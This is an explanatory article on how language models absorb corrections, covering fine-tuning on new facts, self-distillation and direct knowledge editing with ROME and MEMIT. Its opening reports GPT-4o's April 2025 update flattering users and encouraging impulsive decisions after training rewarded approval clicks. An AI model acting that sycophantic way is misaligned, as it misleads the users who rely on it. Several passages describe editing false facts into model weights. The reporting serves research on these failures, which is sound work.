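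That seems to have happened at OpenAI in April 2025. The company released an update to GPT-4o over April 24 and 25. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI had decided something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

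The update combined several changes, including new ways of using feedback, memory and fresher data. One was an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the clicks probably amplified the shift.

A made-up example shows how an extra signal can do this. Suppose the main signal scores a candid answer 0.6 and a flattering one 0.4, while a signal based on users' clicks scores them 0.5 and 0.9. If the clicks count for a tenth of the total reward, the candid answer wins by 0.59 to 0.45. If they count for half, the flattering answer wins by 0.65 to 0.55, so training favors it even though the main signal still scores the candid answer higher.

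OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and it has not shown what the update would have done without the clicks. The account is still credible, partly because the company was describing its own mistake. It also explains why nobody stopped the release. Before launch, OpenAI tested the model on a small group of users, tracking their clicks, their choices between answers and how much they used it. The results were good because the test measured the same approval that the training had rewarded. Some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway. It has since said it would add such tests and treat problems like hallucination and deception as reasons to block a launch.

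Flattery has proved harder to remove from language models than some factual errors. A Russian news report by Губайловский, *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше* (November 2026), described a Stanford study of how the models' known weaknesses have changed over the years. Nearly half had disappeared, on average 16 months after a paper first described them, and the newest models hardly ever invented references. But three weaknesses had grown, including the tendency to agree with users.

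A later case at OpenAI shows how far the effects of a reward can spread. After the company launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, the word "goblin" became 175% more common in ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to an optional "Nerdy" personality. A reward meant to encourage its playful style had also favored metaphors about goblins and gremlins. Nerdy answers made up 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but contained two-thirds of its uses of "goblin", nearly 80 times as many per answer as other responses.

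OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy personality was on, but during training, mentions of goblins and other creatures rose at nearly the same relative rate without it. Some of the model's answers also ended up in the SFT examples for later training, which probably reinforced the habit. The reward was for style and did not come from users' ratings, so the case isn't direct evidence about human feedback. But a habit of sounding certain, if rewarded, could spread in the same way, and it would be harder to notice than mentions of goblins.

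OpenAI removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause, so OpenAI added an instruction to the prompt in Codex, its programming tool, to stop the model from mentioning goblins.

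## What happens when new facts are trained into the weights

Supervised fine-tuning on written answers, such as a sentence naming the new health minister, can put new facts into the weights. It can also cause errors on facts the model previously got right, and the model may learn to repeat a new fact without being able to use it.

### Old facts that go wrong

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Google's PaLM 2-S on short factual questions, such as where a place is or who founded an organization. They counted a fact as unknown if none of 170 answers sampled from the base model was right, and as highly known if the model's most likely answer was right under all ten prompts they tried. They then built training sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts.

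The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. Its accuracy on other questions peaked after five to ten passes through the data, when it had learned most of the known examples and few of the unknown ones. At that peak, a model trained only on unknown facts still answered 95.6% of highly known test questions correctly, but only 55.8% after 50 passes, when it had learned the whole training set.

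A simple formula fitted the overall results well:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 · K − 8.3 · U

K is the share of the training set that consists of known facts the model has learned, and U is the same share for unknown facts. If half the set is unknown, the predicted accuracy is 36.9 + 3.65 = 40.6% when the model has learned only the known half, and 36.4% once it has learned the unknown half too. In the actual run with that mixture, accuracy also fell by about four points, from 43.0% to 38.8%.

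The damage also extended to types of questions that were not in the training set, but it depended heavily on the mix of known and unknown facts. In the natural mix, where about a third of the facts were unknown, accuracy on highly known facts fell only from 98.0% to 95.5%.

Gekhman and colleagues suspected that the model was learning to answer without any basis in what it knew. Replacing the unknown answers with "I don't know" stopped the decline, and the model was then right on 61.8% of the questions it answered. However, it answered fewer than 60% of all the questions, and this method doesn't teach the model the new facts.

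### Self-distillation

In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights on 8,000 facts it already knew and 8,000 it did not. They then tested it on other facts it had known well before, which they had held out of training. Accuracy on these peaked at 93% and then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the new facts. When the researchers trained the model without the unknown facts, accuracy stayed near 96%, so the loss came from learning new facts and not from fine-tuning itself.

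Their remedy, self-distillation, uses an earlier copy of the model as a teacher. They train the model on known facts for one pass, so that it learns the question format, and freeze a copy. The model then trains on all the facts, with a penalty for moving away from the frozen copy's probabilities. For a single token, the loss is

L = −ln q(right answer) + λ · Σᵢ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / qᵢ)

The first term is the usual next-token loss. In the second, pᵢ is the probability that the frozen copy gives to token i, and qᵢ is the probability from the model in training. This term is zero when the two agree, and λ sets how much it counts. (The researchers set λ to 1. They also sharpened both sets of probabilities, which makes the most likely tokens count for more, but the example below leaves that out.)

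Suppose the training set places an invented city, Bergadena, in Greece. The frozen copy has never seen the name and assigns probabilities of 50% to Italy, 30% to the United States, 15% to Spain and 5% to Greece. Ordinary fine-tuning pushes Greece toward 100%. With the penalty, the loss is lowest when Greece has 52.5%, Italy 25%, the United States 15% and Spain 7.5%. The model now answers "Greece", but the other countries keep the same proportions relative to one another.

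The table shows results at the end of training. LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, was the best of several methods that limit changes to the original weights.

| Training method | New facts learned | Held-out known facts right |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| Known facts only | none in training | 95.8% |
| Attention weights only | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| LoRA | 94.8% | 83.4% |
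| Self-distillation | 93.4% | 90.8% |

Self-distillation therefore cut the loss from 15 points to about 2, and the model still learned almost as many new facts. Changing only the attention weights protected old facts just as well, but only because the model learned hardly any new ones. In a related test, a penalty on only the 76 tokens that the frozen copy ranked most likely worked about as well as the full penalty, while a penalty on 76 random tokens did nothing. The protection seems to come from preserving the order of the plausible answers.

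Two models, with 7 and 8 billion weights, gave similar results. Losses were larger for facts that a model knew less firmly, at 18 to 21 points under ordinary fine-tuning.

The effect was smaller with realistic training data. Kaplan and colleagues fine-tuned the small Qwen model on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a public set of instructions and answers. With ordinary fine-tuning, accuracy on known facts ended 7.4 points below its peak but only 2.6 points below where it started, a loss of about six of the 229 test questions. With self-distillation, it ended 1.7 points below its peak. A typical round of assistant training probably does much less harm than training on thousands of unfamiliar facts.

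### Why a new city disturbs Milan

Kaplan and colleagues considered three possible causes. The model might learn a habit of guessing, as the earlier study had suggested. It might run out of room for facts. Or new facts might interfere with old ones that the model represents similarly.

To separate these explanations, they taught the model the countries of invented places. In one version, the names recombined pieces of real ones, as Bergadena does with Bergamo and Pasadena. In the other, the names were random codes such as Loc_fcfb46ee. The model learned every new fact in both versions. With a million new facts, its score on real places such as Milan fell by 39 points after training on the realistic names and by no more than 4 after training on the codes. If the cause were a full memory or a general habit of guessing, the score should have fallen about equally in both versions.

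The researchers also made the names gradually more code-like and taught the model 10,000 names of each kind. The similarity column compares the original model's internal numbers for the new names with those for real cities.

| Kind of name | Similarity to real cities | Points lost on known places |
|---|---|---|
| Random code | 0.45 | 2.1 |
| Realistic name with two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 |
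| Realistic name with one piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 |
| Realistic name | 0.71 | 10.3 |

They explain this by treating the weights as a memory in which similar names share storage. Training on one new fact then changes other answers by

change in Greece's score for Milan = push toward Greece × overlap of Bergadena and Milan

Suppose a model scores Italy 2 points above Greece as the answer for Milan, and learning about Bergadena raises Greece's score for that city by 4. With an overlap of 0.7, Greece gains 2.8 points for Milan and overtakes Italy. With an overlap of 0.1, Greece gains only 0.4 and Italy stays ahead. When the model learns about thousands of new cities in many countries, their effects on Milan's scores partly cancel out, but the net effect still grows with the square root of the number of cities, so a hundred times as many cities would disturb the scores ten times as much.

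This account predicts the order of the results but not their size, as the researchers acknowledge. The codes had a similarity of 0.45, well over half that of the realistic names, but did about a fifth of the damage. It's also possible that the model learned to guess only about names that look like codes. The change in the model's internal numbers for real places is evidence against that. These numbers shifted by about 5% in training on codes and 11% in training on realistic names, and self-distillation reduced the second shift to about 5%.

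This is the clearest evidence that corrections can move errors elsewhere instead of repairing or hiding them. The model gets Bergadena right and Milan wrong, and a developer who checks only the new facts will see a perfect score. The practical danger depends on scale, though, and adding one minister's name is far from the conditions that caused the 39-point drop.

Similar wording can also spread errors. Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, invented people with a birth year, a death year, a university and a field of study. They taught a model about some of these people, then fine-tuned it on questions in which one kind of fact, such as the field of study, came up only for people it had not learned about. Its accuracy on that kind of fact fell by more than half for the people it already knew. Including some familiar people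 in those questions limited the drop.

After training on unfamiliar people, the model paid less attention to their names and relied more on the surrounding words, which would explain why errors spread to questions with similar wording. Training on a small amount of known material at the end restored much of the attention to names and much of the accuracy, so a developer may be able to repair some of the damage with little extra training.

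Even a single text can have side effects. Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025), in *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, trained models on 1,320 short texts, one text per experiment. One of them linked joy to the color vermilion. Afterward the model also used "vermilion" for sand, human skin and polluted water. The researchers measured this as the average of

probability of the word after training / probability before training

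over unrelated prompts on the same theme. A word can become a hundred times more likely and still be too rare for users to notice, so a high ratio alone doesn't prove harm. But in this case the word did appear in the model's answers.

The side effect was predictable from the probability the model had given the key word in its original text. It was common when that probability was below about one in a thousand and rare when it was higher. That is a bad sign for training on breaking news, since the most important news is often the least expected. Sun and colleagues reduced the effect by 50% to 95% with two methods, one that rewrites the training text and one that discards the largest weight changes.

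### Reciting a fact and using it

A model can also learn a new fact too narrowly, so that it can recite the fact but not use it. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) taught invented facts to Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion weights. One fact was that Zorvathine is a metal that melts when cooled below −10 °C. A model that can recite this will answer correctly when asked what happens to Zorvathine below −10 °C. To use the fact, the model has to work out that someone who wants to melt the metal should cool it, or that liquid nitrogen would melt a Zorvathine container.

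The researchers compared two kinds of training data. One repeated the same statement in two fixed formats. The other had 24 varied examples, which reworded the fact, asked about it, applied it to a situation or contrasted it with ordinary metals. They then graded answers to new questions both strictly, requiring the right conclusion, and leniently, also accepting answers that stated the fact without solving the problem.

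After training on repeated statements of a fact, models scored 26 to 28 percentage points higher under lenient scoring than under strict scoring, so they often recited the fact and still got the question wrong. The gap was only 3 to 4 points after training on varied examples. Eight times as much repetition did not consistently improve the models' use of the fact. But training on 24 varied prompts that only asked for the fact or reworded it reduced the gap from 27 points to 5. Variety itself seems to help, even when none of the examples shows how to use the fact.

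A model can write this varied material itself. *New News* (Park, Zhang and Tanaka, 2025) used 75 invented news items and 375 questions about what followed from them. For example, one item defined the "addiplication" of x and y as (x + y) · y, and the models had to work out the addiplication of 3 and 4, which is 28. Qwen models with 3 to 32 billion weights usually answered well when the news was in their context, but they did poorly after ordinary fine-tuning on it.

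The best remedy Park and colleagues found was to have the model write questions about each news item and answer them with the item in its context. They then trained the model on the questions and answers without the item. The larger models then did almost as well in math and coding as they had with the news in context. They improved less on discoveries, records and political events, which are closer to ordinary news. The researchers reported each model's best score during training, so all the fine-tuning results are somewhat better than a developer could expect.

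The model learned almost nothing from this method when the training text included the news item before each question. As in the Canberra example near the start, training pushes up a right answer's score in proportion to one minus its probability. Suppose the model gives 28 a probability of 10% without the definition and 98% with it. The definition then shrinks the push from 0.90 to 0.02, a factor of 45. Because the model can copy the answer from the text, the weights hardly change. Park and colleagues point out that textbooks and scientific papers have this structure, since they define a term before using it.

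### Twenty facts in a row

A model that stays in use would have to learn one fact after another. O'Neill and colleagues therefore taught the smaller Qwen3 model twenty facts in sequence, each time starting from the weights left by the previous fact. They tested it on the first nineteen, using strict grading. The model answered 1% of the questions correctly when trained on repeated statements and 46% when trained on varied examples. On a second set of invented facts, the scores were 3% and 37%.

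It wasn't clear from this whether varied examples made a fact more durable or reduced the damage to facts learned earlier. So the researchers taught the model one fact and then ten others, and changed the training data for the first fact and for the later ten separately. The table shows the percentage of questions about the first fact that the model still answered correctly.

| How the model learned the original fact | Ten later facts repeated | Ten later facts varied |
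|---|---|---|
| Repeated statements | 9.0 | 47.8 |
| Varied examples | 7.8 | 44.2 |

The way the later facts were taught made a difference of 37.6 points, but the way the original fact was taught had no clear effect. This is surprising because safety training on narrow data wore off sooner in experiments by Huang, Chen and Dong. It also means that a developer can't protect a correction just by teaching it well, since one careless later update could still remove it.

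Repeated statements may do more harm simply because they change the weights more. Twenty-four training steps on one sentence moved the weights further than 24 steps on varied examples, and the researchers did not control for this difference. They also forced each new set of added weights to work in a different direction from the earlier sets, but this raised accuracy on questions about using the facts only slightly, from 44.4% to 46.7%.

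The lost facts had not disappeared completely. For each one, the researchers compared the log-probability of the original statement at three points:

share remaining = (now − before learning) / (just after learning − before learning)

In 54 cases, the model had learned a fact from repeated statements but could no longer answer any question about it. The median share remaining in these cases was 69%. Of the wrong answers, 69% contained material from a fact the model had learned later. For example, such a model might answer a question about Zorvathine with a different invented fact.

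This suggests that the later facts suppressed the earlier ones without fully overwriting them. But much of a gain in log-probability can remain even after the probability itself has fallen sharply. Suppose learning raised a statement's log-probability from −40 to −10 and later training lowered it to −19.3. The statement would keep 69% of the gain, yet be about 11,000 times less likely than it was just after learning. The researchers did not show that anyone could recover the lost answers.

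### Comparison with a fact in the prompt

Before any training, the model answered 4% of the questions correctly. With the relevant fact in its prompt, it answered 91% correctly under lenient grading.

Even after twenty rounds of training on varied examples, the model used the facts better when they were in its prompt. On questions about using the facts, it scored 46% from its weights alone and 77% when O'Neill and colleagues put each fact back in the prompt. The training also made the model somewhat worse at using its prompt. When the prompt contained facts the model had never trained on, its score fell from 83% before the twenty rounds to 74% after them.

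Its general abilities suffered more. On 100 unrelated questions about math, general knowledge and formatting, its score dropped from 81% to 62%. Training on twenty facts did more harm than training on billions of tokens of mixed web text did in Öncel and colleagues' study, where the models' average scores hardly changed. This is probably partly because no old text was mixed in with the new facts. Larger models and gentler training might also do better.

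Some researchers try to train into the weights what a model gains from having new text in its prompt. They use the same model as both teacher and student, but only the teacher sees the text. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) have the student write an answer, then train it to match the teacher's probabilities along that answer. The method that protected Milan is also called self-distillation, but its teacher was an older copy without the new fact, used to limit how much the student changed. Here the teacher has the fact in its context, and training the student to match it is meant to teach the student the fact.

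Shenfeld and colleagues tested this on about 200,000 tokens of Wikipedia text about natural disasters in 2025, after the model's cutoff. They report that the model learned more and forgot much less than with ordinary fine-tuning. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) reports a similar advantage for a related method in three models that had already been post-trained.

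In the twenty-fact experiment, however, this kind of distillation kept 27% to 31% of answers about earlier facts correct, much better than repeated statements but worse than the 46% for fine-tuning on varied examples. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote those examples, while the small Qwen model was its own teacher in the distillation runs. A developer without a stronger model to write the examples might get a different result.

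### Training only on what the model knows

A developer can also avoid the problem by keeping unfamiliar facts out of fine-tuning. Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, did this with 3,468 ordinary prompts and answers. Software split each answer into separate claims and wrote five questions about each factual claim. The base model answered each question twice. A claim counted as known if at least two questions got a supporting answer and no more than two got a contradicting one. About 79% of the factual claims passed. Another language model then rewrote the answers without the claims that failed, or replaced an answer with a refusal if too little of it was left.

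The researchers fine-tuned a Qwen3 model with 4 billion weights on the original and the rewritten answers. The share of its claims supported by evidence rose from 76.6% to 84.2% in descriptions of 500 people and things from many fields, and from 36.0% to 56.2% in 500 short biographies.

Much of this improvement came from the model saying less. It refused to write 252 of the biographies, up from 4, and the total number of supported claims fell by about half. The biographies it did write had about ten supported claims each, as before, but eight unsupported ones instead of eighteen. Even that comparison makes the method look better than it is, because the people the model still wrote about were probably the better-known ones. The model also refused more questions that it should have answered.

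To check that the unknown claims were responsible, Becker and colleagues varied the share of unknown claims in the training set while keeping the prompts and the number of refusals the same. When the model trained only on known claims, 52% of the claims in the biographies were supported. This fell to 39.5% when half of the training claims were unknown and to 39.1% when all of them were, so at least in this model, making half the claims unknown did about as much harm as making them all unknown.

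This kind of training can't teach a model that Paul Lind is the new health minister, because it would remove his name, which the base model doesn't know, from the training answers. It makes sense for fine-tuning meant to teach a style or format, with the news coming from a search or further pretraining.

### Results on the five tests

None of these studies ran all five of the tests described earlier for a lasting correction, but their results cover parts of four. The table leaves out Becker and colleagues' knowledge-aligned fine-tuning because that method adds no new fact to test.

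| Method | Rewording | Consequences | Related facts | Later training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning on many new facts | Not tested | Not tested | Fails | Not tested |
| Self-distillation from an older copy | Not tested | Not tested | Mostly passes | Not tested |
| Repeated statements | Passes at first | Fails | Not tested | Fails |
| Varied examples | Passes at first | Mostly passes at first | Not tested | Fails about half the time |
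| Questions and answers the model wrote | Not tested separately | Nearly matches the prompt in math and coding | Not tested | Not tested |
| Distillation from a copy with the fact in its prompt | Better than ordinary fine-tuning | Unclear | Less forgetting of general abilities | Fails more often than not |
| Fact in the prompt | Passes | Mostly passes | Leaves the weights alone | Mostly passes if the fact stays in the prompt |

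Varied examples help a model use a new fact, and the penalty based on an older copy of the model protects what it knew before. A developer could combine the two, but none of the studies in the table reports having tried it.

None of the experiments tested whether an old answer comes back after a new one overwrites it, and most couldn't have, because the model had no old answer for the facts they used. It had never learned a different country for Bergadena, and it had never heard of Zorvathine. *New News* comes closer, with an invented sprinter who replaces Usain Bolt as the fastest man in the world, but its questions measure only whether the model gives the new answer. Replacing Anna Berg with Paul Lind is harder than adding a name, because the weights already make Berg the more likely answer.

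## What happens when one stored fact is edited directly

Knowledge editing changes a model's weights directly, without a set of training examples. Software identifies weights that help produce "Anna Berg" as the health minister, then calculates a change to them that makes the model answer "Paul Lind". Unlike most of the fine-tuning experiments on new facts, knowledge editing usually targets facts the model already has, so researchers can use it to test whether a correction removes the old answer.

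The best-known method is Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which Meng, Bau and colleagues introduced in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022).

### Where a model looks up a fact

Meng and colleagues tested where GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, recalls facts. They gave it prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and saved the numbers it computed at each layer and token. Then they ran each prompt again with random noise added to the subject, "Space Needle" in this example, which lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Finally, they kept the noise but restored the saved numbers for one layer and token at a time. If this made "Seattle" likely again, that layer and token probably mattered for recalling the fact.

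Across 1,000 facts, restoring the last layers just before the answer made the right answer more likely, as expected. Restoring the middle layers at the last token of the subject also helped. There, the neurons' output raised the probability of the right answer by up to 6.6 percentage points, compared with 1.6 for attention.

Meng and colleagues therefore treated a middle layer as a store of keys and values. The key, k, is the pattern of neuron activity that the subject's name causes. A matrix of weights, W, turns it into a value, v, which carries what the model has learned about the subject:

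W k = v

To edit a fact, ROME changes W so that the same key returns a different value. These keys and values are unrelated to the ones in attention.

### One edit, step by step

Suppose the aim is to move the Space Needle to Paris. ROME first computes the key k\* by averaging the neurons' activity at the end of "Space Needle" after 50 random openings, so that the edit will work in different contexts. It then searches for a value v\* that makes "Paris" the likely answer, with a penalty for changing how the model continues "Space Needle is a". Up to this point, the weights are unchanged. The update is

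Ŵ = W + Λ (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

Ŵ is the edited matrix. C measures how strongly other keys use each neuron and each combination of neurons, and C⁻¹ is its inverse. Meng and colleagues estimated C from Wikipedia text. ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row. Λ is the difference between the new value and the old one, scaled so that the edited matrix returns exactly v\* for k\*. The change is "rank-one" because all its columns are multiples of Λ.

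In a simplified layer with two neurons, the first is active for every Seattle landmark and the second only for the Space Needle. When active, the first adds 2 points to Seattle's score and the second adds 1. Both are active for the Space Needle, so its key is (1, 1), and Seattle gets 3 points while Paris gets 0. The edit should reverse these scores.

Suppose C is 9 for the first neuron, which many other keys use, and 1 for the second. Then C⁻¹k\* is (1/9, 1), the divisor is 10/9, and Λ is −2.7 for Seattle and +2.7 for Paris. The second neuron's weights change by 2.7, but the first neuron's change by only 0.3. For the Space Needle, Paris now scores 3 and Seattle 0. For Pike Place Market, which activates only the first neuron, Seattle still scores higher, 1.7 to 0.3. Without C, each neuron's weights would have changed by 1.5, and Paris would have scored higher for the market too.

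Meng and colleagues tested ROME on 7,500 false facts from their CounterFact dataset. After each edit, they checked whether GPT-2 XL gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one. It did in 100% of cases with the original wording and 96% with other wordings. For nearby subjects that the edit should not affect, the model gave the right answer the higher probability 75% of the time, down from 78% before editing. When they used ordinary fine-tuning of one layer instead of ROME, that figure fell to 40%.

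"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" presents ROME, which edits one fact at a time, as a tool for studying how models store facts. Each edit also works in only one direction. Editing "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" does not change how the model completes "The iconic landmark in Seattle is".

A follow-up method, MEMIT, edits many facts at once and spreads the changes over several layers. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) reports that it handles about 100 times as many edits as other methods of the time. *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024) writes the change to each layer as

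Δ = (M − WK) Kᵀ (C + KKᵀ)⁻¹

where the columns of K are the keys of all the facts and those of M are their new values. The formula balances the new facts against the old keys in C, so an edit can fall short. With one neuron, a key of 1, a value that should rise by 3 and a C of 0.5, the change is 3/1.5, or 2.

### A mask that brings the old facts back

ROME's success on CounterFact does not show that it erased the old facts. Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) tested whether those facts survive in *One Mask to Rule Them All* by looking for a single way to undo many unrelated edits. They applied a mask of ones and zeros to the edited matrix, where each zero switches off one weight. They trained the mask to make the original answer more likely than the new one while switching off few weights and otherwise keeping the model close to its original behavior.

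For ROME, the researchers trained one mask per model on 3,000 edits and tested it on 1,700 others. In three models with 1.5 to 7 billion weights, the masks reversed 68% to 82% of the new edits while switching off 10% to 15% of the weights in the edited matrix. This suggests that different edits depend on some of the same weights, since a mask trained on one set of facts should not otherwise work on another. For MEMIT, masks that switched off less than 9% of one edited matrix reversed 70% to 78% of new edits. The ROME masks also reversed 77% of edits in GPT-2 XL and 59% in Llama 3.2 3B when the edits involved kinds of facts absent from the masks' training.

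The mask has no information about the facts in the new edits, so the original answers must have come from the model. Holmov and colleagues conclude that ROME and MEMIT suppress old facts without overwriting them. In GPT-2 XL, a ROME edit made the edited layer's contribution to the answer about 35 times as large as normal. Attention in later layers then picked up this signal, while the neurons in those layers contributed about as much as before. The mask removed most of the extra attention.

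The researchers also applied the mask while ROME was making new edits, and the success rate fell from 98% to 38%. More than a third of the edits still worked, so they overstate the result slightly when they describe the masked weights as necessary for editing.

The evidence for suppression is good, but it covers only these two editing methods. ROME changes one matrix in one layer, so any traces of the old fact in other layers will remain. Ordinary training can adjust all the layers at once and may weaken those traces too, but the study didn't test fine-tuning or preference training. It also replaced true facts with false ones, and a well-known truth may be harder to suppress than outdated information about who is minister.

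### Ripple effects

If an edit only suppresses one answer, the facts that depend on that answer may not change. In *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) define the ripple effect of an edit as the other facts a model has to add, change or delete to stay consistent. For example, when Lionel Messi moved from Paris Saint-Germain to Inter Miami, his league and country of residence also changed, but his nationality didn't.

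Their benchmark, RippleEdits, contains 5,000 edits and six kinds of test. One edit gives the musician Prince an invented brother, Nicholas Carminowe. The model should then

- name Prince as Carminowe's sibling
- use what it knows about Carminowe to give the professions of Prince's siblings
- include him among the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records, who is Prince
- give the same answer for "Prince Roger Nelson"
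- keep Tyka Nelson as a sibling
- leave Prince's mother unchanged.

Three editing methods did poorly on most of these tests across five models, though larger models did better. Putting the new fact in the context gave the best scores.

Holmov and colleagues argue that suppression explains these failures. It may be part of the reason, but if the model stores Messi's team, league and home as separate facts, even completely overwriting his team could leave the other two unchanged. An editor would then have to change each one.

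Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, measured both sides of the problem in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights:

wanted spread = related facts that changed correctly / related facts that should change

damage = facts that were right and then changed / facts that should stay the same

On average, five editing methods updated 62.5% of the facts that should have changed and damaged 64.7% of the facts that should have stayed the same. This is much more damage than ROME's CounterFact scores suggest, probably because CounterFact checks facts about other subjects, while these tests include other facts about the same subject. Editing one fact about Messi changes what his key returns, and his nationality depends on the same key.

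Huang and colleagues' own method, which works out the changes to related facts together, improved both kinds of score by at least 7%. It also skips edits that it calculates to be risky, which may account for some of the gain.

### Tests with ordinary questions

Another weakness in earlier tests made editing look almost perfect. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark called QAEdit from three popular sets of factual questions. They used six methods to correct Llama 2 7B's wrong answers, making each edit on a fresh copy of the model. The edited models then answered 38.5% of the questions correctly on average, whereas earlier studies had reported success rates of about 96%.

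Most of the difference came from how the earlier studies ran their tests. They often used the same prompt for the edit and the test. They also fed the model the correct answer while it was answering, a practice called teacher forcing. If the right answer is "Horacio Coppola" and the model starts with "Horace", the test replaces that with "Horacio" and checks only whether "Coppola" comes next. Many tests also gave partial credit for each matching token.

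The tests also cut off the model's output at the length of the right answer, which hid later mistakes. One edited model was supposed to answer "April 1st" and wrote "April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd". When Yang and colleagues asked Llama 3 8B bare questions after ROME edits, it was right 95% of the time when its output was cut off and 48% when it stopped on its own.

Results varied widely by method around the 38.5% average. A restricted form of fine-tuning scored 61%, ROME 59% and MEMIT 55%, while a method called GRACE scored 1%. In some of the failures, the model gave the new answer and then kept writing. These edits changed the fact, but a user would still have received a wrong or confusing answer.

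### Teaching a story in place of an isolated fact

A model might use a new fact better if it learned how the fact connects to others. Gao, Kujanpää and colleagues (2026), in *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories*, replaced short statements with stories written by Google's Gemini 3. For example, they taught a model that McDonald's has a new chief executive, an invented person named Robert Sterling, by giving it a short story about his appointment. The model then wrote questions that require the new fact as one step in reaching the answer, such as "What is the slogan of the company led by Robert Sterling?"

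The researchers then used distillation, as in the experiments on new facts. The teacher copy had the story in its context, and the student copy usually did not. This method trains the student on examples, whereas ROME calculates a change to one matrix.

The table shows the percentage of questions Qwen3-32B answered correctly after it learned realistic changes of officials, executives and headquarters. AlphaEdit, a successor to MEMIT, restricts changes to directions that other stored keys do not use. The methods in the last two rows both use stories, but in the second-to-last row the training questions ask for the new fact directly.

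| Method | New fact, reworded | The same, reasoning first | Question that depends on the fact | The same, reasoning first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 37.7 | 6.2 | 3.0 | 0.9 |
| MEMIT | 61.7 | 7.0 | 3.6 | 1.4 |
| AlphaEdit | 63.2 | 13.5 | 4.3 | 3.6 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 100 | 97.7 | 86.5 | 83.5 |
| Stories, direct questions | 98.2 | 96.5 | 88.7 | 92.0 |
| Stories, multi-step questions | 99.4 | 97.1 | 93.8 | 94.4 |

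Edits made with ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit mostly disappeared when the model wrote out its reasoning before answering. Even when the prompt used the edit's exact wording, AlphaEdit's score fell from 96.5% to 17.5%. This fits the view that such edits only suppress an old answer, though the reasoning may also have changed the context so much that the edit no longer took effect.

Ordinary fine-tuning did almost as well as the stories on questions that needed one new fact, but the stories were much more useful for questions that combined two or three. With reasoning, the model answered 99% of these correctly after training on multi-step questions, compared with 37.5% after ordinary fine-tuning.

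Gao and colleagues also tried their method with isolated facts instead of stories, and the scores fell substantially. Some of the teacher's written reasoning shows why. The teacher treated a bare statement that conflicted with its existing knowledge as something the user wanted it to accept for that question, and the student copied this behavior.

False facts caused a similar problem. One model trained on the false claim that Harry Kendall Thaw was married to Vishal Bhardwaj recalled the claim, called it fictional and returned to its old answer. Training on the teacher's full reasoning made such reversals less common. On a set of false facts, the model then answered 83% of dependent questions correctly, compared with 27% after ordinary fine-tuning.

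When the models learned in five successive batches, their scores on the earlier batches fell only modestly, and the researchers found no loss on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. But the models sometimes applied a new fact where it didn't belong.

### A thousand edits in a row

A developer who used editing to keep up with the news would have to make many edits to the same model. When Yang and colleagues made 1,000 edits one after another, ROME and MEMIT ended with success rates of 0.2% or less. Fine-tuning kept about 40% of the new answers but badly damaged unrelated ones. MEMIT did better when it made all the edits in one batch, as its design allows, but no method got above 30% in batch tests on Llama 3 8B.

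An earlier paper, *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024), found that models edited with ROME or MEMIT forget gradually at first and then collapse. Models edited with MEMIT lasted longer, but some of the edits failed even before the collapse.

A model can also suffer damage that ordinary tests miss. One example concerns how it chooses between a web page and its weights. Anand (2026), in *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, measured this choice with

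M = log P(page's answer) − log P(remembered answer)

The formula for M applies when a page contradicts the model. If the model gives the page's answer a probability of 60% and its own answer 20%, M is ln(60/20), or about 1.1. Some of the test pages reported a real change, and others made a false claim. All the questions were about facts that had not been edited.

A cautious form of LoRA gave the clearest result. After 1,000 successive edits, Qwen2.5-7B scored 62.75% on MMLU, the same as before. But with false pages, the spread of M across facts had shrunk by 36%, so the model distinguished less between cases. After MEMIT, MMLU fell slightly, to 60.5%, and the spread shrank by 38%.

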